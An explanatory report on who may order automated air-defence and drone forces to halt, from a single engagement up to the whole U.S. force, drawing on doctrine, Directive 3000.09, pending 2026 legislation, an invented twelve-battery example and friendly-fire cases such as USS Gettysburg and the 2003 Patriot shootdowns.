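# Tiered Authority to Halt Automated Military Forces, from One Platform to the Whole Force

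## What a halt is, from one engagement to a whole force

Some weapons now in service can fire without a person approving the shot. Patriot and THAAD, the U.S. Army's two main systems for shooting down missiles at medium and high altitude, both have an automatic mode, and their operators need ways to stop them. A halt is any order or automatic action that stops an automated system from using force or from operating. The question is whether one officer, who can halt one weapon today, should also be able to halt an army.

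Under a tiered halt rule, the number or rank of the people who must agree to a halt rises with how much it is meant to stop. A captain acting alone could stop her own battery, while stopping every battery in a theater of war might take three generals. The rationale is that a mistaken halt of one launcher does little harm, whereas a mistaken or malicious halt of a whole air defence could give an enemy the opening it wants. But a fault that strikes every weapon at once calls for a wide halt quickly, and three generals take longer to reach than one. Military doctrine covers narrow halts in detail, but very little published work deals with wide ones, so arguments about them have to rely on analogy and calculation.

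### Orders that stop firing

Air defence crews have separate words for several kinds of halt, and American manuals define them. The U.S. Army (2020) does so in its field manual on air and missile defence, dated 22 December 2020. The newest wording is in *Brevity* (2025), a list of radio code words shared by five American services, issued by the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA) and dated 25 April 2025. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense*, a guide for troops outside the air defence branch, has its own definitions. Its public copy is undated but probably predates the 2020 manual, because it cites an older law-of-war manual. The 2020 wording is slightly out of date, since much of it comes from JP 3-01, the joint manual on countering air and missile threats, and a new edition of JP 3-01 appeared on 6 April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary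 of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.

The table combines these definitions. The entries on missiles and self-defence in its last two rows are inferences, because the manuals do not cover those points.

| Halt | What it stops | Missiles already in flight | Tracking | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Firing at one target, in an emergency | Crew destroys or diverts them if it can | Not specified | Right remains |
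| Cease engagement | The firing sequence against one target | Continue to intercept | May continue | Right remains |
| Cease fire | Firing, and any opening of fire | Continue to intercept | Continues | Right remains |
| Engage hold | Automatic engagement of one target (Patriot and THAAD only) | Continue to intercept | Not specified | Right remains |
| Stop fire | One fire unit's engagement sequence, while something in the unit is unsafe | Not specified | Not specified | Right remains |
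| Weapons hold | All firing except in self-defence or on a superior's order | Not specified | Not specified | Explicit exception |
| Stand-down | The unit's operation | No rule found | Probably stops | Right remains, but the means may be gone |
| Switching off | Whatever the system was doing | Missiles that need its guidance lose it | Stops, if the system is a radar | Right remains, but the means may be gone |

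Hold fire is distinct because it also applies to missiles already in flight. Crews receive the order mainly when the target turns out to be friendly or neutral, so letting the missile arrive would cause the harm the order is meant to prevent. The U.S. Army's 2020 manual requires crews to keep missiles in flight from intercepting "if technically possible". ALSSA's code list omits that condition and has crews destroy the missiles, but the condition still applies in practice. A shoulder-fired heat-seeking missile, for example, steers itself after launch, so hold fire can stop only the next shot.

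Commanders usually order cease engagement or cease fire to save ammunition. For example, when two batteries are engaging the same hostile aircraft, a commander may order one to stop to conserve its missiles. A missile already in flight continues, because a hit is still acceptable.

The 2020 manual treats cease engagement and cease fire as a single order, while ALSSA separates them. In ALSSA's list, cease engagement applies to a specified target, while cease fire means stop firing and do not open fire, with no target named. Read literally, cease fire is the wider halt, but a crew could not tell from the words alone whether it covers one aircraft or everything in the sky. The rest of the radio message presumably makes the scope clear. An automated battery would need the scope written into the order.

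Allies can also misunderstand these orders. ALSSA notes that hold fire, cease engagement and the weapons control calls differ in meaning from the NATO code words. In NATO usage a "weapons" call concerns the munitions a unit has left, so an allied crew could mistake an American order restricting fire for a call about ammunition.

Of these orders, engage hold bears most directly on automation. It stops a Patriot or THAAD system in automatic mode from engaging one specified target, while automatic mode keeps running for everything else. The Army uses it mainly to keep the system from starting a redundant engagement while an earlier one is still under way. Engage hold is thus a very narrow halt on an automated weapon, and it is part of routine doctrine.

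Stop fire is nearly as narrow, but it deals with danger inside the fire unit. Under the U.S. Army's techniques manual, anyone in the unit who notices the danger may give the order. The engagement may resume once the crew has fixed the problem.

Unlike all of these, weapons control status is a standing setting, made before any particular target appears. Under weapons free, units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Weapons tight, the normal setting, limits them to targets identified as hostile under the rules in force. Weapons hold limits them to self-defence and to targets that a superior orders them to engage. The area air defence commander, who runs air defence for a whole theater, sets the status or delegates the power to set it, as U.S. Air Force doctrine also allows. A status applies to a given area and time, and it can differ by weapon, block of airspace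 or type of aircraft. A battery could be at weapons hold for helicopters and weapons free for ballistic missiles at the same time. Fire control orders, which include hold fire and cease fire, apply to single engagements whatever the status is.

Whether a headquarters needs to send a halt depends on how it controls its units. Under centralized control, a fire unit must get permission for each engagement, so headquarters can stop it by withholding permission. Under decentralized control, a unit may keep engaging unless the higher headquarters intervenes. A unit that has lost all communications fights on under the last rules it received. According to the U.S. Army's techniques manual, changes already scheduled still take effect on time. A general therefore cannot halt the unit during a blackout unless the halt was scheduled beforehand.

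The right of self-defence remains in force under all of these orders. The Army counts fire control orders and weapons control status among its rules of engagement, and it holds that self-defence is inherent in all of them. Human crews use judgement to decide when that exception applies, but an automated battery would have to rely on its software to classify the threat. If the software mistook an approaching friendly aircraft for an attack on the battery, the battery could fire under the exception just when the halt was most needed. The manuals do not discuss this problem, but it follows from how they frame the rules. A designer would have to decide whether a halted battery may still defend itself automatically or only when a person says so.

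### Standing down and switching off

A unit under cease fire keeps its radar on and its crew at their consoles, while a stand-down takes units out of operation. The term "stand-down" has little basis in doctrine. The U.S. Army's techniques manual lets a commander stand units down for rest or maintenance as part of managing alert states, which set a unit's required readiness, crew and radar emissions. The manual does not cover missiles in flight, probably because no commander would send a crew to rest during an engagement. Ordering a stand-down because the weapons themselves have gone wrong extends the term, and the manual has no procedure for it.

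Switching a system off is blunter still. ALSSA's code word for this is STRANGLE, followed by the name of the system. The list gives the example STRANGLE PARROT, which tells an aircraft to switch off the transponder that identifies it as friendly. Even this small step makes the aircraft harder for its own side to recognise.

Cutting a radar's power can cause problems immediately. Some interceptors need guidance from the ground until they hit, and if the crew cuts the power while one is in flight, it will not reliably reach its target and cannot be ordered to destroy itself. Hold fire and cease fire each determine what happens to a missile in flight, but cutting the power may not.

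### Why a halt needs a safe state

A system's safe state is what it does once halted, such as landing, holding position, tracking without firing or returning control to people. Someone has to choose it in advance.

What a machine does after a halt has to be decided in advance, because a drone, for example, cannot simply stop in the air. A fixed-wing aircraft that stops flying will fall and may hit people below. It can circle instead, which air crews call by the code word ANCHOR, but circling burns fuel and only postpones the decision. If it lands where it is, the enemy may capture it. Flying home takes time and requires working navigation, which it may not have if faulty navigation was the reason for the halt. Returning control to a person works well for one drone with a pilot standing by, but badly for three hundred drones halted together, since few forces would keep three hundred spare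 pilots at their stations. These points are based on how aircraft fly and on simple counting, not on doctrine.

An air defence battery's natural safe state is the one that cease fire already describes, in which the radar keeps tracking and the launchers stay still, because other forces depend on the battery's warnings. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) lists early warning among the tasks of air defence forces. Their sensors detect attacks, and the units warn other forces at risk and, where appropriate, civilians. Short-range weapons depend heavily on these warnings. Under the U.S. Army's 2020 manual, Avenger launchers and guns used against rockets and mortars fire on locally delegated authority, because there is no time to ask higher up, and are meant to make full use of early warning. If an officer halts a radar along with its launchers, those short-range units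 lose some of their warning although nobody meant to halt them, so the effective scope of the halt, meaning what actually stops, is larger than what the order named.

Good design can limit this. The U.S. Army's short-range manual defines integration as combining systems so they can work singly or together without harm to the individual parts. A network that met that standard would lose little when one member dropped out. But the definition is a design goal, and it isn't evidence that any particular network meets it.

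### The steps of scope

Halts can cover anything from one shot to everything a country fields. Six steps are enough for most purposes.

- **One engagement.** A battery ceases fire on an aircraft because a neighbouring battery has already launched at it. This is ordinary doctrine.
- **One platform.** An operator sends a single armed drone home because its camera has failed. The case is invented.
- **A unit.** A commander stands down one battery for maintenance, as the techniques manual allows.
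- **An area network.** Technicians find false tracks in the system that links several batteries and radars, and a commander shuts it down. The incident is invented, but the type of system is real: in 2020 the U.S. Army was developing one, IBCS, to join all its air defence sensors, launchers and command posts.
- **A theater.** The area air defence commander puts every unit in the theater at weapons hold as a truce between governments takes effect. The definitions permit this; the occasion is invented.
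- **The whole force.** A defence ministry halts every automated weapon it owns, on every continent, because a bad software update has reached all of them. None of the orders defined above stretches this far, since the area air defence commander's rules end at the edge of the theater.

A halt's scope should not serve as a measure of its severity. Under a theater-wide weapons hold, the radars keep running, units may defend themselves, and one message can lift the hold. A stand-down of a single battery takes away its launchers, its radar and its crew's readiness together. Either could weaken a defence more, depending on the circumstances. A tiered halt rule based only on scope would require more signatories (the people who must agree to a halt) for the weapons hold than for the stand-down, and its designer would have to justify that choice.

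A narrow halt order can also have wider effects than intended. In training flights, ALSSA's term TERMINATE ends a local engagement without affecting the rest of the exercise. This works because the other crews hear it and know to carry on. Machines that depend on the halted unit's data would need some equivalent way to know that they should continue.

### The twelve-battery example

Comparing wide halts with narrow ones requires something to count, so suppose that twelve automated batteries stand in a ring around a city, numbered 1 to 12 like the hours on a clock. Each pair of neighbours covers the segment between them, so batteries 3 and 4 share one segment, and batteries 12 and 1 share another. Each battery fires automatically unless a halt stops it.

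A battery stops a given target with probability 0.8. It normally handles 8 targets in one wave of attack and can handle 10 if necessary. Real batteries have similar limits on capacity, and ALSSA provides code words for reaching them. FULL means that a unit already has its maximum number of missiles in the air, and SATURATED means that its radar has no capacity left and can barely pick up new tracks.

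Three radars supply the ring. One feeds batteries 1 to 4, another feeds 5 to 8, and the third feeds 9 to 12. The radar groups meet in the segments between batteries 4 and 5, 8 and 9, and 12 and 1, where the two batteries that share the segment use different radars. As a backup, a single fusion node, a computer that merges the tracks from all three radars into one picture, shares every track with every battery. If one radar stops sending tracks, its four batteries can still receive tracks from the other two as long as the node is working.

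In the terms above, halting battery 3 is a halt of one unit, and halting all twelve together is a halt of an area network. Several such rings would make up a theater's defence.

All the numbers are invented and describe no real system, but they stay fixed so that the results of different halts can be compared. The layout has no reserve battery in the middle and no fighters overhead, and all twelve batteries are alike. The U.S. Army, by contrast, lists a mix of different weapons and sensors among its principles, so that one system can make up for the limits of another. A real defence would probably have more to fall back on than this ring does, so the ring may make some halts look more damaging than they would be.

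## Who may order a halt under present rules

Under American rules, the rank needed to order a halt rises with the halt's scope, but one person is always enough. If battery 3 in the twelve-battery ring began firing at airliners, its operator could stop it from her console. If all twelve batteries did so, the order would have to come from someone senior enough to command them all. The United States therefore already has a kind of tiered halt rule, based only on rank.

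### From the console to the President

The operator's power to order a halt has the clearest written basis. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the American military's main policy on weapons that can select and fire at targets by themselves. It requires these weapons to have clear procedures for trained operators to switch their functions on and off. The procedures work only on the operator's own system. An operator at another battery who sees battery 4 misfiring can warn its crew or call headquarters, but she cannot stop it.

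A battery commander can stop the whole battery, and a brigade commander can stop every battery in the brigade, because subordinates must obey lawful orders. If one brigade ran a networked ring of twelve batteries, its commander could halt them all with a single message. Halting an area network is harder when it links units that answer to different headquarters. If batteries 1 to 8 belonged to one brigade and batteries 9 to 12 to another, the lowest officer able to halt the ring would be the one who commanded both brigades. That officer might be far away and know little about what the ring was doing. This is an inference from how chains of command work, not a rule in the manuals.

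At the next level, the area air defence commander can put every air defence unit in a theater at weapons hold, but cannot halt drones that attack ground targets. Only the theater commander, whom American law calls a combatant commander, can halt all automated forces in the theater. By law, the chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff can pass orders along that chain but commands no forces. A halt that covers two theaters therefore has to come from the Secretary or the President, and either can order it alone.

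| Scope of the halt | Lowest person who can order it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One engagement | Operator | Directive 3000.09 and Army manuals |
| One platform | Operator | Directive 3000.09 |
| A unit | The unit's commander | Ordinary command |
| An area network | The lowest commander over every linked unit | Inference from ordinary command |
| A theater, air defence only | Area air defence commander | Joint and service doctrine |
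| A theater, all automated weapons | Theater commander | Law and ordinary command |
| The whole force | Secretary of Defense | Law and ordinary command |

The services that own the equipment can also order a wide halt. In late November 2023, a V-22 Osprey, a transport aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed off Japan, killing all eight people aboard. About a week later, the head of Air Force special operations stood down his own Ospreys, and the Navy's aviation engineering command issued a grounding bulletin for every variant. They did so without waiting for a panel of generals from several commands to agree. This is the closest recorded case to halting a whole force over a possible shared fault, but the analogy is limited because grounding a transport aircraft does not leave a city open to missiles.

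### Command by negation and self-defence

Under the U.S. Navy's system of command by negation, the officer commanding a group of warships assigns each part of the battle to a subordinate, such as one commander for air and missile defence and another for anti-submarine warfare. These subordinates act without asking permission and report what they are doing. The superior steps in only to forbid something, so silence counts as consent. The Navy adopted this arrangement because an attack by anti-ship missiles could be over before a request for permission was answered. Decentralized control in Army air defence works in much the same way.

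An automated weapon under human supervision follows the same pattern, with a machine as the subordinate. American doctrine seems to be moving towards this. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring"; at present, a person initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the doctrine is carried out, though, the monitor's most important power will be to order a halt.

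A unit that needs permission for each shot holds its fire while it waits for a slow headquarters, but a unit that may fire until someone forbids it keeps firing during the delay. If a veto required three signatures, the second unit would keep firing until the third person signed.

Self-defence also limits halts ordered from above. The Joint Chiefs' standing rules of engagement give every unit commander the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The commander may restrict how individual soldiers defend themselves, but the unit's own right remains. Because that right belongs to the commander rather than the weapon, a superior can order a battery to switch off its automatic mode without infringing it, provided the crew can still fire by hand. Against a salvo too fast for manual firing, however, the commander would have an obligation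 that she could not meet. The unclassified rules do not appear to settle whether she could then switch automatic mode back on. Many commanders would probably do so and justify it afterwards, so even a general's halt may not hold on a battery under attack.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from its operator. This class includes operator-supervised weapons, which are designed so that operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. Only supervised weapons have this ability by definition. Other autonomous weapons still need procedures for deactivating their functions, but the directive does not guarantee that an operator can call back a munition already on its way. One of the department's ethical principles for AI, which the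 directive repeats, comes closer to such a guarantee by calling for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

The directive also provides for an automatic halt that needs no order. A weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. For example, a drone that reaches the edge of its assigned area without finding its target would have to stop searching or ask its operator. This halt covers a single engagement, and the directive has no equivalent for a group of weapons that are all going wrong in the same way.

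The directive may not cover some of the equipment that a wide halt would involve, because it excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. The ring's fusion node does not fire weapons, but it feeds tracks to twelve batteries that do. Lawyers could argue over whether the node is part of a weapon system. If it is not, the directive does not require anyone to be able to switch it off cleanly.

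The directive requires several signatures only for starting to develop or field a weapon. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times, joined by the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend installations with people in them against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at equipment. The ring would probably qualify if it guarded a base, but this is less certain if it guarded a city.

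No such panel exists for stopping a weapon. The military services, together with the Pentagon's research and testing offices, must monitor fielded weapons for changes that call for new tests, and this monitoring might well reveal a shared fault. But the directive calls for further testing in response and does not name anyone to halt the copies already in use. It does require combatant commanders to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing and approval. A theater commander who learned that a software update had undermined the tests would have good grounds to stop the affected weapons in his own theater. Other theater commanders would have to decide for themselves or wait for the Secretary.

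A commander can also end a weapon's autonomous operation while keeping the weapon in use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a legal commentary from July 2026, describes the Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company. The drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but operators reportedly make the final decision on each strike. On this account, a weapon is autonomous partly because someone chooses to let it act alone. An officer could reverse that choice with an order and leave the drones flying. This may be the least disruptive way to halt autonomous operation across a large force, as long as there are enough operators to take over the decisions.

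### The rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, known as NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published its commentary, and no new text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon could have approved a revised directive without publishing it, as it did with the April targeting doctrine. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 text is the best guide to the rules.

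A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a hurried update if the revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the judgement of commanders and operators. The administration has so far responded by pointing to accountability. The White House's fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), states that commanders and agency heads are accountable "at every level". A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* likewise placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command.

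A commander can be accountable for a weapon without having the means to stop it. If the new text dropped the rule on deactivation procedures, a commander could still order a halt, because that authority comes from command and not from the directive. However, the weapon might have no reliable way to carry out the order.

### Two drafts in Congress

In June 2026 senators put forward several bills on autonomous weapons. The one that went furthest is part of the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the draft would require weapons to allow supervision by human operators, include "methods for intervention or termination", and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. It would also write the existing review process into law and set up a repository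 of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could help reveal a shared fault by collecting reports from different theaters in one place, but Liang's account does not connect it to a power to halt.

The other draft, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, is more specific about who can stop what. It requires clear procedures for trained operators to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". The 2023 directive refers only to system functions, without the word "all". A battery whose operator could stop the launchers but not the radar might satisfy the directive, but it would probably fail the bill's test. The bill requires only that a full switch-off be possible, so a crew could still choose to stop only the launchers and keep the radar tracking.

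The HALO Act also requires a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. It defines this commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative command over the weapon. Read literally, that would be the theater commander on the operational side, since the President and the Secretary are civilians, and could be a general in the service that owns the weapon on the administrative side. The drafters probably had someone closer to the battery in mind. In either case, the bill gives "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" to one designated commander and does not provide for a group.

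The act would require the Secretary to issue rules, within 90 days of its passage, that give autonomous weapons the same chain of command as operations without them. Authority to order theater-wide halts would therefore stay where it is now.

The HALO Act is stricter than the directive when a weapon cannot act within its limits. The directive lets the weapon continue after further input from the operator. The bill would require the weapon to end the engagement until both the operator and the commander have evaluated the problem, though one person could still order a stop.

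Under the bill, lost communications would also cause a partial halt. An unmanned weapon that lost contact could not select and attack targets that an authorized operator had not already chosen. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which the 2023 version omits. Under existing Army doctrine, an air defence unit that loses contact keeps fighting under its last instructions. The bill's rule would not apply to crewed batteries, so a communications blackout could stop a force's drones from attacking new targets while its missile crews kept firing.

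Neither draft had become law by early December. The House passed its version of the defence act on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's law firm briefing, *Defense Readout* (2026). Liang reports that the House text tells the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons, but gives less detail than the Senate's and defers more to the Pentagon. The Senate's attempt to begin debate on its version failed on 14 July, and committee staff have since been negotiating a compromise. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package that might include the act. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reported him as saying that the text might come out that weekend.

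If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic chairmen, because the Democrats won both chambers in November. Jack Reed, who is in line to lead the Senate committee, co-wrote the bill that the committee's language on autonomous weapons largely follows, so that language could return next year even if Congress drops it this year.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

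On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a plan for the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new military command for drones and other autonomous systems. A memorandum of the same date set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare the command by 1 October 2027. A later memorandum, dated 30 November and obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), requires the Pentagon to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January. Each military service is also to set up its own component command under the new one (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

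Vincent writes that the plan's new unified combatant command needs statutory authorization, but a legal analysis in the National Law Review concludes that the President can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as he did when he re-established Space Command in 2019. The commander would still need Senate confirmation, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described might require legislation. The National Law Review analysis is more convincing on creating the command because it cites the statute and a precedent.

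*Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the command's start-up funds depend on a budget bill whose passage was already in doubt in October. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for the command in the defence act as weak.

The command's effect on halts would depend on whether it fights or only supplies. Its approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is mostly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems, but also to deliver "persistent combat power". The Senate committee's draft proposes a similar command that would employ its forces "through other combatant commands". Under that model, a drone unit sent to the Pacific would answer to the Pacific commander, who could halt it. The new commander could advise him to stop, and might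 be able to withhold a software update or ground a type of drone for safety, as the services did with the Osprey. Two four-star officers could then disagree about whether the same drones should fly, and only the Secretary or the President would rank above both.

If the new command kept control of its units wherever they went, one officer could halt autonomous units in every theater with a single order, which no officer can do now. This would be the fastest way to stop a shared fault, but an enemy who could impersonate that officer would gain a great deal. The plan does not specify whether the command would keep that control. The November memorandum allows the Secretary to "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no legislation. That passage concerns purchasing and administrative powers, but a Secretary could probably delegate authority over a cross-theater halt in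 a similar way, without a public debate.

### Whether several signatures would be new

None of these texts requires a second person to agree before a halt takes effect. The directive and both Senate drafts cover whether a person can stop a given system and leave wider halts to ordinary command. They require several people's approval only to develop, field or resume using a weapon. On this evidence, a halt that needs several people's approval would be new to American practice.

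Operation orders and parts of the rules of engagement are classified and could contain a special procedure for halting forces across a theater. Liang's account of the committee draft is also a summary and may omit details.

Coalitions come closer to an exception, because governments that lend forces to an allied commander usually keep the power to withdraw their own units. A theater's defence can therefore include units that several governments control. But each government can stop its own units without the others' consent, so more people can order a halt, whereas a rule requiring several signatures would leave each of them with less power to do so.

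A multi-signature rule would take away powers that commanders already hold. An area air defense commander who can now put a theater at weapons hold on her own authority would first need colleagues to agree. The Secretary could impose the rule on his subordinates by order, just as he can limit their other powers. He could not bind the President, who could still order the halt alone. Congress could try to bind the President by statute, but a President would probably resist this as an intrusion on his powers as commander in chief.

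## Local halts in practice: cases from air defence

Every tiered halt rule leaves the narrowest halts to one person near the weapon, on the assumption that they will notice a mistake and stop it in time. Friendly fire is a fair test of that assumption because almost nobody argues afterwards that the shot was right. In the four cases below, air defenders fired on aircraft of their own side, and in most cases somebody already had the authority to stop the firing without asking anyone else.

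### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had answered American air strikes with missiles and drones. Fabey, in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*, describes several hours of fighting off these attacks. The cruiser then fired two SM-2 anti-aircraft missiles at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier. One jet went down after its crew ejected, and the second missile narrowly missed the other.

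The Navy released a redacted investigation a year later. The table gives the crucial minutes as Air Force Times reports them, in Greenwich time, when the date was still 21 December. The last column is inferred from the chain of command.

| Time | What happened | Who could have stopped the firing |
|---|---|---|
| Before 23:25 | The cruiser's crew marks the returning jets "unknown" and takes them for anti-ship missiles | The cruiser's captain |
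| 23:25 | The first report of an engagement goes out. The strike group's lawyer sees a friendly track on the supposed missile | The cruiser's captain, the battle watch captain, the admiral |
| By 23:26 | The cruiser has fired at both jets. At about this time someone calls "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit | The same three |
| Until almost 23:30 | The battle watch captain gives no order to stop | The same three |

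The battle watch captain served on the staff of the admiral commanding the whole group, Carrier Strike Group 8, and was not one of the cruiser's officers. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this kind, describes the battle watch captain as the admiral's appointee and argues that either the admiral or the appointee could have ended the engagement "with a word". The investigators found that for almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave none of the available orders to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire.

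The five-minute delay did less harm than its length suggests, because both missiles had left the ship within about one minute. A cease fire order sent thirty seconds after the first launch might have prevented the second. Once the second missile was in the air, only a hold fire order could have helped, since it also applies to missiles in flight. For most of the remaining time, the only thing left to prevent was a possible shot at a third Super Hornet, which the cruiser tracked but did not fire on.

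The admiral had the same short window. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the investigation found the admiral should have stepped in to prevent the shot at the second jet. Under command by negation, the cruiser could carry on because no superior intervened. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain now at the RAND Corporation, told the same outlet that senior officers are obliged to override orders that could be wrong or dangerous.

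The people closest to the missiles had some of the poorest information about the aircraft around them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that just before the engagement, the watch in the cruiser's combat information centre changed, a helicopter landing reduced the ship's radar coverage, and the system that identifies friendly aircraft malfunctioned. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the incoming watch did not know about the malfunction. The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. Eyer writes that in these conditions the ship's task was to destroy anything it had not positively identified as friendly, so a missing identification was enough to make a jet a target.

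The investigators concluded that people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. In Eyer's account, one operator on the cruiser had earlier received a valid friendly reply from the jet. Another recognised it from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the computer system delayed the report. Someone on the carrier announced over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act on it. Eyer wrote before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed informants, so these details may be wrong. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives a matching outline, summarising the investigation as finding that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

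Those calls probably came from people who could warn the cruiser but could not command it. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames, among other things, the crew's lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for insisting when a colleague is making a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the crew also relied too heavily on information from the ship's systems. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a shortage of supply tankers had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. People who have hardly worked together are probably slower to contradict one another, particularly during an attack.

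The second missile most likely missed the jet without anyone on the cruiser disabling it. If someone had disabled it, the case would include a halt that worked. The Washington Times leaves that possibility open by writing that the missile "deactivated before impact". But the jet's crew told investigators that they switched on the afterburners, saw the missile's motor burn out, and felt their aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them before exploding in the water. The Aviationist gives the distance as 100 feet, which fits, since a Super Hornet is about 60 feet long.

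The identification fault extended beyond this ship. A Navy officer told TWZ that the problem was "across the board", and the service has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that the cruiser shares with many other warships. A captain could discover that his own equipment was unreliable but could not see that the same fault ran through the fleet. This crew did not properly report even its own failures up the chain. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk. The earliest useful halt would have been to take the cruiser off air defence duty until its identification system worked, but the people who could have ordered this never received the report they needed.

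### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base and killed both airmen. The battery's software had classed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the display showed it heading straight for the battery's crew. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery interrogated the aircraft electronically, got no reply, and fired in self-defence. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The board judged that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

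The crew had full authority to hold their fire, but nothing on the screen gave them a reason to. Their superiors could not easily have stopped them either, because the battery had arrived ahead of its communications equipment and could reach its battalion only through a relay at another battery. This also left the crew without a wide view of the airspace. Even a weapons hold would not have prevented the shot, because the crew thought they were acting in self-defence.

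A day or two later, an American F-16 pilot whose instruments showed a radar locked on to his aircraft fired at the radar and hit it, without knowing whose it was. It belonged to a Patriot battery, which lost the use of the radar, but nobody was hurt.

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, the Army tried to put a person back between the software and the launch. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the first version of Directive 3000.09, describes what followed in *Army of None* (2018). Crews kept their launchers in standby, which prevented them from firing, and brought them to ready only when a threat appeared. On 2 April, a battery supporting the advance on Baghdad saw a false ballistic missile track, which Scharre attributes to interference between Patriot radars. The crew received an order to bring the launchers to ready. Because the system was still in automatic mode,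 it then fired without a further decision from anyone. Its missiles hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

On this account, the battery had one control for whether the launchers could fire and another for whether the software or an operator made that decision. The restriction used only one of them.

| Who decides to fire | Launchers in standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
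| Software (automatic mode) | The software picks targets but cannot fire | The battery fires by itself |
| Operator | Nothing fires | The battery fires when the operator says so |

The restriction kept the battery in the top left-hand cell, with its launchers idle but its software still classifying tracks and choosing what to engage. This looked as safe as the cell below. But in automatic mode, the order to make the launchers ready worked as permission to fire. Whoever gave the order may well not have understood that, since it sounds like a preparatory step. Putting an operator in charge before readying the launchers would have left the final decision to a person.

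The same thing could happen in the twelve-battery ring around the invented city. Suppose false tracks appear at battery 3 and its commander puts the launchers in standby but leaves automatic mode on. A raid begins, and the commander returns the launchers to ready. If the usual eight real targets arrive while three false tracks remain, the battery faces eleven apparent targets and can handle ten. It would leave at least one unengaged, possibly a real one, and might waste up to three engagements on false tracks.

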